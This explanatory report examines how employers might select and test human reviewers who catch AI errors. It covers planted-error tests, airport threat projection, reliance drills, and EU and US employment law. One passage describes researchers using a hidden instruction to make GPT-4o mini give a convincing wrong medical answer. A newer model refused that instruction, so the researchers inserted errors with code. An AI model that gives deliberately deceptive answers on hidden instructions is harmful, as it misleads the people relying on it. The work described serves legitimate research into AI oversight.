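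The formula also compares the test with random hiring, which almost no employer uses. personnelSelectionUtility replaces r with the difference between the new method's validity and the old one's. In its example, the new test has a validity of 0.35 and the existing method 0.20, which cuts the estimated benefit by 58%. If an agency's present interview has a validity of 0.1 for catching AI errors, replacing it with a test of validity 0.2 gains 2.1 points, rather than the 4.2 gained over random hiring. Using both would gain more. If they are uncorrelated, the best combination has a validity of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22, and gains 2.6 points over the interview alone.

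Changing the AI system after hiring can make the estimate wrong. Brady and colleagues expect the link between traits and performance to depend on features of the automation, such as its reliability. For instance, a disposition to trust machines may help with a system that rarely fails and hurt with one that often does. If a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%, a gain of 4.2 points means less than one extra error caught per 1,000 cases, instead of about four. The remaining errors may also be of a kind the original test didn't measure.

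### When does a weak test pay for itself?

Defenders of selection can accept all these doubts and still recommend a cheap test. A gain of 4.2 points is hardly noticeable in one reviewer's work, but if a state decides a million cases a year with an AI that is wrong in 10% of them, its reviewers would catch 4,200 more errors. Cabrera and Raju make a similar argument about jobs in which differences between individuals are worth little but employers hire many people. They also suggest that employers could estimate the reduction in errors instead of converting everything into money.

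To decide whether the test is worth buying, though, an employer does need to put some value on an error. The test breaks even when:

V × E × T × r × i × SD = C / p

V is the value of catching one error, E is the number of wrong outputs a reviewer sees each year, and T is the number of years the reviewer stays. C is the cost of testing one candidate, and p is the selection ratio. The SD is a proportion, 0.15 rather than 15. The test is worth its cost if the left side is larger.

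A reviewer who checks 2,000 cases a year for three years, with 10% of the outputs wrong, will see 600 wrong outputs. At r = 0.2, a reviewer from the top fifth would catch about 25 more of them than an average one. If the test costs $100 per candidate, the employer spends $500 to test five candidates for each post, and breaks even if catching each extra error is worth $20. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, the break-even value rises to about $2,000, which would make the test too expensive for checking most invoices but not for checking cancer scans.

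This calculation leaves out wrong overrides. In the Nevada example, the referees wrongly rejected 45 of the 900 correct rulings. If the test merely picks more suspicious people, catching four more errors will also mean about 11 more wrong overrides. The test is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong override, even if the test costs nothing. A test that picks people who are better at telling wrong rulings from correct ones avoids these extra overrides.

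The condition can also make a nearly worthless test seem worth buying. If catching an error is worth $500, a $100 test needs a validity of just 0.008 to pay for itself with the reviewer who sees 600 wrong outputs. No employer could confirm a correlation that small. An employer would need results from about 3,000 people to reliably detect even a validity of 0.05, and without them it could not be sure that high scorers were better reviewers rather than worse ones.

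## Can a test with planted AI errors identify good reviewers?

A test that plants known errors among real cases can probably identify better reviewers, but it has to be much longer than most employers would expect. It directly measures how well people catch errors, so the employer doesn't have to guess which traits or qualifications predict this. The best evidence comes from airports, where security staff who spot more fake threats in X-ray images also find more of the real weapons that testers try to smuggle past them. There is much less evidence for written AI decisions. Peh and colleagues' work-sample test of AI use comes closest to what an agency would need, but they have so far tried it only on simulated candidates.

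### How to build the test

To test applicants for its referee posts, Nevada could take closed appeals whose correct outcome nobody disputes, remove the names, and have the AI write a ruling for each. Peh and colleagues put every fact a candidate needs into the case materials, because they want to measure skill with AI separately from knowledge of the job. An agency hiring referees would want to measure both, so it should supply the evidence but have candidates rely on their own knowledge of benefit law.

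The agency then plants errors in some of the rulings. These should resemble the AI's real mistakes, such as relying on the wrong state's law. Peh and colleagues plant two kinds of error that are common in machine-written summaries: statements the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant information. Omissions matter because a reviewer can check every sentence of a ruling and still not notice that it leaves out a witness.

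Asking the AI to write its own errors doesn't always work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, used a hidden instruction to make GPT-4o mini give a convincing wrong answer to a question about heart sounds. The newer model that Peh and colleagues used refused a similar instruction all five times, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. Peh and colleagues now have the model draft its answer normally, then use code to insert the error.

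A planted error also has to be plainly wrong once someone points it out. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a task in which people listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten of the suggestions were supposedly impossible, including "Screwing in loose screws", though a bent paperclip will turn some small screws. The researchers scored over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person copied, so someone who ignored the assistant would get a perfect score. A test for reviewers avoids this scoring problem by including correct outputs and scoring both sensitivity and the response criterion.

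Candidates should get about as much time per case as reviewers get at work. Peh and colleagues record how long people take but leave it out of the score, since scoring speed would favor candidates who approve everything unread. A few practice cases should come before the scored ones. Barzantny (2024), in *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, found that novices learning to monitor automated air traffic improved mainly at the beginning of the test. Without practice, the score would therefore partly reflect how quickly people get used to the screen.

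Finally, the agency should try the test on its present referees and on an AI. The trial with referees would identify cases that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, which can't distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. The trial with an AI would show whether candidates could use one to cheat. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft with planted errors and the source documents, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. If candidates can take such a test at home, a high score may only show that they used a chatbot. The result also suggests that many planted errors are too easy, because a second AI check would have removed them before any reviewer saw the case.

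### How many planted errors are enough?

Chance has a large effect on short tests. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The variance of the true rates is then 0.15², or 0.0225. If a reviewer with a true rate of p faces n planted errors, chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n to the observed rate. Averaged over all reviewers, p(1 − p) is 0.60 − 0.60² − 0.15², or 0.2175. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between people:

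reliability = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2175/n)

Each validity in the table is 0.50 multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, where 0.50 is the assumed validity of an infinitely long version of the test.

| Planted errors | Reliability | Validity | Cases needed if 5% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 400 |
| 39 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 780 |
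| 87 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1,740 |

With four planted errors, a candidate who catches all of them has an expected true catch rate of only about 72%. Beck and colleagues' annotation task had four wrong suggestions among its scored tables, which was enough to compare large groups but far too few to rank individuals. Psychologists usually ask for a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when someone could lose a job over a score.

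The number of planted errors needed also depends on how much reviewers really differ. If the true standard deviation were 10 points instead of 15, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 92 planted errors.

The table's last column shows why errors need to be planted. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a candidate spends ten minutes on each case, the candidate would need 130 hours to encounter 39 natural errors. Someone would also have to establish which outputs were wrong, which reviewers themselves find difficult.

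Wrong overrides need even more cases, because they are rarer. If reviewers reject 5% of correct outputs on average, with a true standard deviation of 4 points, a reliability of 0.80 takes about 115 correct outputs. A test that measured both kinds of mistake well could look like this:

| Type of ruling | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct and unremarkable | 85 |
| Correct but surprising | 30 |
| Cites the wrong law | 13 |
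| Adds a fact that isn't in the file | 13 |
| Leaves out important evidence | 13 |
| Total | 154 |

Checking these 154 rulings would take almost 26 hours at ten minutes each. An agency could cut that to about five hours by using extracts that take two minutes each, but extracts don't test whether a candidate will read a whole file. Putting several errors into one long ruling saves less time than it seems to. Peh and colleagues note that questions about the same case are not independent, so test designers should treat them as a single unit.

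The formula also assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. If all 39 were false citations, a candidate who habitually looks up citations would catch nearly all of them, and the test would reliably measure only that habit. Peh and colleagues cite research on performance tests in education showing that success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. Using 13 errors of each of three kinds is a compromise, because it tests more than one habit but includes too few errors of each kind to give a dependable score for that kind.

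### Fake threats at airports

Airports have planted errors in real work for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was fake and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss.

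Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They worked out how many images each screener would have to see for a dependable score:

| Reliability | First half-year | Average | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 214 | 324 |
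| 0.9 | 357 | 481 | 728 |

The airport needed several times as many planted threats as the calculation for reviewers suggests, because its screeners were good and had similar hit rates. With an average hit rate near 90%, these figures imply that true hit rates had a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. As hit rates rose over the four years, the differences between screeners shrank and the scores became less reliable, until no screener saw enough images in a half-year for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

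The airport also ran covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a chance of about 85% instead of 79%. This corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16 between the fake-threat score and the result of a single covert test. But a single pass or fail is a very noisy measure of skill, and most screeners had only two or three tests, so the score's correlation with skill itself is stronger than 0.16.

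An employer choosing new staff can't rely on this result alone. Buser and colleagues averaged scores from the six months before and after each covert test, so they were partly comparing performance over the same period rather than predicting later performance. They also had no usable data on false alarms, so some high scorers may simply have stopped more bags. An earlier study they cite, by Mitroff and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.31 between fake-threat scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

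A test for people who have never worked as screeners is a closer parallel to hiring. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test shows 256 black-and-white images for four seconds each, half of them with a gun or a knife. It uses familiar weapons because it is meant to measure how well people see objects that are rotated, covered or buried in clutter, and its score counts false alarms as well as hits. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger reported in 2006 that scores correlated at 0.41 with the detection of projected threats over 17 months of work. With 86 screeners, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.57. Even a correlation of 0.22 would make the test worth using at many airports.

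Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the test and 453 hired under the old procedure. After about a year in the job, the first group did much better on a separate test with many kinds of prohibited item. But they were also 14 years younger on average, and 70% of them were men, against 31% of the other group. Hiring method accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores before adjustment for age and experience, and about 7% of the remaining variation after it. Even the adjusted figure is doubtful, since everyone in the old group had at least two years' experience and hardly anyone in the new group did. To find out how well the test predicts performance, an airport would have to test all its applicants, hire some of them regardless of their scores, and measure how well they later did the job.

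CASRA also has a commercial interest in the test, which it markets to airports in *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners*. Schwaninger, who co-wrote both studies, is affiliated with CASRA. The correlation of 0.41 is still the best evidence that a few hours of testing can show who will catch more errors at work, but X-ray screeners search images and do not have to resist a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

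### Monitoring tests for pilots and air traffic controllers

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) selects trainee controllers for the company that runs Germany's air traffic control. Applicants take tests of memory, attention, speed and spatial ability. Those who pass go on to two work samples, in which they guide simulated aircraft through an airspace and update flight information while doing other tasks. *Validating ATCO Selection and Training* (Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues, 2024) followed 603 successful applicants through their training, which 70% completed.

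Trainees who scored better on the work samples performed better in the classroom and on live traffic, and were more likely to finish. Better scores on the cognitive tests went only with better performance in the first, mostly theoretical phase. This supports testing the job itself, but range restriction may hide much of what the cognitive tests predict, because weak scorers on them had dropped out at the first stage and DLR recommended only about 6% of all applicants for training. The summary tables show which links were significant but not how strong they were. The work samples also measured how well people control traffic themselves, which is different from noticing that a machine has controlled it badly.

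DLR researchers have developed a test for that second skill. In *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff had 90 applicants for aviation jobs watch an automated traffic system while a camera tracked their eyes, then control it by hand. Applicants who looked at the right things at the right times controlled the traffic better afterwards, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.21, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.40. Two of the four scenarios were too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing people. The automation never made a mistake while the applicants were watching, so the experiment couldn't show who would have caught one.

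A later experiment, reported in *What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020), did include failures. It recorded the eye movements of 101 people monitoring a system that failed at irregular intervals, and these predicted about 76% of successful detections. People who caught a failure had looked at the relevant information more often, especially just before and during the failure. But an employer needs to know whether someone who monitors carefully during the test will still do so months later, and eye movements recorded during a failure don't show that. *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* (Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues, 2015) described work towards a version for hiring, and DLR still describes the successful use of eye tracking in selection as an aim.

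### Face matching and annotation

Officers who use face-recognition software do a job much like X-ray screening. The software suggests people who resemble the face in a photograph, and the officer decides whether any of them is the right person. A test can show candidates pairs of photographs and count both the false matches they accept and the true matches they reject. The pairs have to be as alike as the ones the software produces, because the software has already removed the easy cases. People take ordinary face-matching tests without seeing a software suggestion, so an agency would have to test separately whether good matchers still do better than others when the software ranks the wrong face first.

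Companies that pay people to rate AI outputs can plant items with known answers and drop annotators who miss too many. This costs little because annotators handle many short items. But companies tend to plant errors that are easy to write and to mark. Most people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught confused digits, so a screening test full of them would pass many annotators who miss errors that take subject knowledge to spot.

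### Does a good reviewer stay good?

A single test is useful only if the people who catch more errors today still do so next year, on other cases and with another AI. There is some evidence that this skill carries over between kinds of question, but very little on whether it lasts. Raees and Papangelis list how reliance changes over time among the less explored topics in their field.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI. The correlation between the two was 0.64 where they could measure solo ability best. So people who do well alone tend to do well with AI, but a test of unaided skill would misjudge how well many people work with AI.

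People who did well with the chatbot on questions it could answer by itself also did well on questions it couldn't. The estimated correlation, after allowing for chance, was 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). This is encouraging because someone who just deferred to the chatbot would do well only on the first kind. But each person used only one chatbot, so the result doesn't show that people who work well with one AI will work well with another. Participants could also question the chatbot, whereas many reviewers just receive a finished output.

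The results were different when people couldn't discuss the AI's recommendations. In a second data set, from 1,621 people given such fixed advice, Riedl and Weidmann found that groups with AI did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Individuals differed in how much they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as they differed in judgement. Their accuracy would therefore probably change with the AI's error rate, and a ranking of reviewers made with one system might not hold for a better or worse one.

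Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate*, found signs that people learn different strategies for using AI depending on the kind of help they have seen before. If reliance also rises and falls with trust from one decision to the next, as *Adjust for Trust* supposes, a candidate's score may depend on the order of the cases, so the employer should show every candidate the cases in a comparable order.

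However, a direct measure of over-reliance seems to capture something that personality tests miss. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles with AI help. Their rate of over-reliance was a key predictor of how they used different kinds of help, but it correlated only marginally with the five main personality traits.

To check whether scores are stable, researchers can test the same people twice, some weeks apart, and correlate the results. Barzantny repeated the air traffic monitoring test with 19 people after an average of four months and found little or no change in performance. But a group's average can stay the same while its best and worst members change places. Nineteen people are also too few for a precise estimate, since even if their two scores had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run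 from 0.20 to 0.83.

The reliability estimate from the airport data doesn't show whether a screener's skill lasts. Buser and colleagues paired each projected threat with the next one and put the two in different halves, so both halves covered the same days. A screener who was excellent in January and poor in June would still have looked consistent. The X-ray test's correlation with 17 months of work is better evidence that a skill can last, at least for a visual skill.

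### What changes between the test and the job?

Candidates in a test know that some of the outputs are wrong, so they look for errors. At work, a referee may see 30 good rulings in a row and start skimming. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the 154-case test above, a quarter of the rulings are wrong, so candidates will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

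If everyone's catch rate fell by the same amount, the ranking would still be right, and the employer would only have to lower its expectations. But some people who are good at recognising errors may be bad at continuing to search for them. A short test with many errors can't detect this weakness, and a test with few errors has to be very long. Not telling candidates how many errors there are, and including some long runs of correct outputs, would help a little.

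Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of the items in covert tests. In earlier research, screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. A planted error in text can be just as recognisable if the person who writes it always changes a date or inserts a citation in a slightly different style.

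A test can also become outdated when the AI changes. If Nevada's tool no longer cites the wrong state's law, as the agency's director says, a test built around that fault would measure resistance to an error that referees no longer see. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test, and recheck every question that depends on how the AI tends to behave. That behavior can change even when the model doesn't. When they added six facts to the materials for one task, the share of runs in which the AI made a particular mistake fell from nine in ten to four in ten. Planted errors are more stable than natural ones because the test designer controls them, but someone still has to check that they resemble the current system's errors.

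Candidates will also tell each other about the planted errors. Someone who has heard about an error can catch it without reviewing carefully, so an agency that tests people every month needs a large stock of cases.

### Testing once or measuring all year

An employer can avoid several of these problems by planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it with the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Reviewers know that drills happen but not when, so the results show how carefully they usually check. The employer can also update the errors for each new version of the AI.

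The test is practical where reviewers handle many cases. Someone who checks 2,000 cases a year, with errors planted in 2% of them, will see 40 planted errors, enough for a reliability of 0.80 under the earlier assumptions. Someone who reviews 500 long files a year will see only 10 at the same rate, so the agency would need about four years to reach that reliability, and both the reviewer and the AI may have changed by then.

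Planting errors during regular work may also improve reviewers' performance. With projected threats, screeners see threats more often, which counteracts the prevalence effect, and they get immediate feedback. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, though Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than from remembering the images. They also warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe after the system indicates that it contains no fake threat.

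Live drills have their own risks. If a referee signs a ruling with a planted error, the agency has to stop it before it reaches the claimant. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and would never run them on live nuclear command systems. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining each drill to the person afterwards, and giving those who fail a simple warning first, then a course if they keep failing.

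However, their pass mark needs changing. In their example, a medical student passes if they report every planted mistake and fails otherwise. An excellent reviewer who catches 90% of errors would fail a five-error drill 41% of the time, while a reviewer who reported everything as wrong would always pass. An agency should combine the results of many drills before judging anyone, and include outputs it knows to be correct so that it can count wrong overrides.

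Employers can't use drills to choose between applicants, because drills measure only people who already have the job. An employer with many applicants could use a test of a few hours to turn away the weakest, then plant errors during a trial period to see who keeps checking. The employer could also check whether the test works by comparing people's scores with the planted errors they later caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the two, it would need results from about 85 reviewers, more than many agencies employ. Smaller agencies would have to share a test and pool their results.

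## Is it fair and lawful to screen reviewers in this way?

Employers can usually screen reviewers lawfully with a test that closely resembles the job, which is also easier to defend morally than a personality questionnaire. But any test can cause legal trouble if one group passes it much less often than another. US law bans employers with 15 or more staff from using genetic tests. European law on AI oversight requires reviewers to be competent but sets out no method for finding them.

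### What the EU's AI Act requires of reviewers

The AI Act sets special rules for high-risk AI systems, including many that help decide on benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

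For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to come under them in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, set later dates:

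| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers providers' quality management, so an employer still can't look up what "competence" means.

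The European Union also weakened a general duty to make staff literate in AI. Employers must now support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The wording of Articles 14 and 26(2) did not change, so the people who oversee a high-risk system will still have to be competent.

### Can competence include a trait?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider doesn't control the workload or choose the staff. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. The measures they list for deployers include testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them.

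Laux and Ruschemeier's work provides only modest support for selection. They take the measure from general work on reducing bias, particularly racial and gender bias in American courtrooms, and leave open whether anyone will produce a useful standardised test for automation bias.

The wording of Article 26(2) doesn't settle the matter either. Competence ordinarily means the ability to do a job, and a reviewer who reliably tells wrong decisions from correct ones has it whatever their personality. A trait such as need for cognition is at best indirect evidence of that ability. However, a reviewer who could find the errors but stops looking after the thirtieth file isn't competent in any useful sense, and the inclination to keep looking is closer to a trait than a skill. The most natural reading is that an employer may consider traits but doesn't have to, and that a good questionnaire score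 wouldn't prove competence. Article 26 also leaves deployers' other legal duties in place, including those under discrimination law.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy, even if that leads to more wrong overrides. They warn that providers may respond by encouraging reviewers to reject too much. An employer could make the same mistake by hiring people like reviewer A, who caught 80 errors in 1,000 decisions but overrode 270 correct ones. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the rights of the 270 people affected by those wrong overrides. Selecting for sensitivity therefore fits the article's purpose better than selecting for distrust.

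### How could an inspector test compliance?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. In one, an inspector with a checklist might ask whether an agency has told its reviewers about automation bias and trained them adequately, and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap to run, but an agency could pass all three checks even if its reviewers approved every AI decision.

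The other approach is an experiment in which reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers record how well they detect and override its errors. Langer and colleagues point out that such experiments need expert staff, the results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat them as the AI and the staff change. They suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

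An agency could show that its oversight works with far less data than it would need to justify rejecting an individual reviewer. If reviewers catch about 60% of errors, an experiment on the whole team needs roughly 370 planted errors to estimate the team's catch rate to within 5 percentage points. With forty reviewers, that is nine or ten errors each, while a dependable score for each person would take about 39.

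It is much harder to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a particular wrong decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough evidence, because the bias shows up only as a pattern, and that people may disagree about which decision was correct. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps. If a referee signed 50 long rulings at one-minute intervals, the log would be better evidence than the referee's score on an entry test. They also note that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour. Courts could have the same doubts about a questionnaire on automation bias.

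Even full compliance with the AI Act may not satisfy data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could be such a decision if the lender relied decisively on the score, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when reviewers are competent and know about automation bias. An agency could best answer this concern with records showing that its reviewers reject the AI's outputs when they should.

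### How US law treats unequal pass rates

Employment law limits how employers can screen for competent reviewers. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. According to the National Law Review, adverse impact is a statistical measure of such differences, not a separate kind of discrimination.

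The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to success in the job, and both excluded Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

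Congress accepted this approach in a 1991 law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the approach, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The rejected candidate shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
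3. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by four federal bodies, treat a test with adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated it by collecting evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Under their four-fifths rule, a group's pass rate generally shows adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

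A moderate difference in average scores can easily break this rule. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread in two groups, but one group averages half a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group lies 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, and so 1.34 above the other group's mean. Only about 9% of the second group will pass, which gives a ratio of 0.45. Lower cutoffs narrow the gap:

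| Higher-scoring group that passes | Other group that passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |

The cutoffs that meet the rule improve review the least. With a validity of 0.2 and the earlier assumptions, hiring the top fifth of candidates adds about 4.2 percentage points to the share of errors caught, but hiring the top nine tenths adds only 0.6. To get the larger gain and still meet the rule, an employer would need a test on which the groups hardly differ, because any gap above about 0.15 standard deviations breaks the rule when only the top fifth are hired.

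The ratio of selection rates can also be misleading when there are few candidates. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The guidelines allow for this, and an agency with 20 candidates can't learn much from the ratio alone.

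### What changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race, which the Constitution forbids. The Office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. The Justice Department told businesses that they could use aptitude and knowledge tests without fear that a difference in groups' results would by itself violate Title VII.

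Federal enforcement was already moving that way. Executive Order 14281 directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to remove disparate-impact claims from its work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The commission's enforcement plan up to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* notes. The federal Office of Personnel Management has removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules.

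The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The White House extended approval for record-keeping under the guidelines to June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for the demographic information involved.

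None of this repeals the 1991 law, and the opinion doesn't bind the courts. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Nevada would have little reason to expect the Justice Department, which brings Title VII suits against state governments, to sue over a test for referees. But a rejected candidate could still sue, and a court might require much better evidence of job-relatedness than the department now does.

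An employer should check a test for unequal pass rates before using it to select people. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex. An agency that finds a large gap in a trial can still redesign the test, but every option is riskier once candidates have taken it for real.

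### How EU law differs

Under EU law, the same problem is called indirect discrimination. A neutral requirement is unlawful if it puts people with a certain ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sex or sexual orientation at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. EU law has no general four-fifths rule, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that EU courts have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics.

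*Kalliri* (2017), a case about police recruitment, shows how this might apply to reviewers. Greece required all candidates for its police academy to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court of Justice accepted that some police work takes physical strength, but said that strength doesn't necessarily depend on height and the academy could test physical ability directly. A trait questionnaire has the same weakness as the height rule, because it measures the ability to catch AI errors only indirectly. Catching those errors is clearly a legitimate aim, but if an employer can test that ability directly, a questionnaire that excludes more of one group is hard to call necessary.

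The GDPR also limits how an employer may collect and use test results. The employer may collect only the data it needs, and it can seldom rely on applicants' consent, because people who want a job aren't free to refuse. If software rejects everyone below a cutoff, that may count as a solely automated decision, which the GDPR allows only under certain exceptions and with safeguards. The employer could have a recruiter look at each rejection, but the recruiter may defer to the test score just as a reviewer may defer to the AI.

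Checking for unequal pass rates can be difficult in Europe because the GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health. The European Union now allows deployers of high-risk AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An AI system that scores job applicants is normally high-risk, so its deployer could use this permission. An employer who marks a paper test by hand would need another legal basis.

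### Which screens carry the most legal risk?

Cognitive tests carry a high risk of adverse impact in the United States, where Black applicants have on average scored well over half a standard deviation below white applicants on many of them. Reasoning ability is one of the more promising predictors of resistance to wrong advice, but the best evidence for this comes from trick puzzles. A court that wanted proof that a test was job-related might not accept that solving puzzles resembles checking benefit rulings.

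A work-sample test has a more obvious link to the job, but groups can score differently on it too. The airport screeners hired with the help of the X-ray test were younger and more often men than those hired under the old procedure. This doesn't show that the test favoured young men, because the mix of applicants may also have changed. To find out, the airport would need pass rates by age and sex for everyone who took the test.

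Personality tests can raise a different problem, because the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to give medical examinations before making a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders, was a medical examination even though the company said it used the test only to measure personality. A short questionnaire on conscientiousness or need for cognition would probably not count as one. A questionnaire on neuroticism is more likely to, because it often covers anxiety and low mood. Neuroticism predicts performance only weakly, so an employer would gain little by taking this risk.

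The same Act requires an employer to show that a non-medical test is job-related and consistent with business necessity if it tends to screen out people with disabilities, and the 2026 opinion on Title VII doesn't change that. For instance, a timed attention test might exclude someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who reviews files very well in a quiet room. The employer may have to provide a quiet room for both the test and the job. EU law also requires reasonable accommodation.

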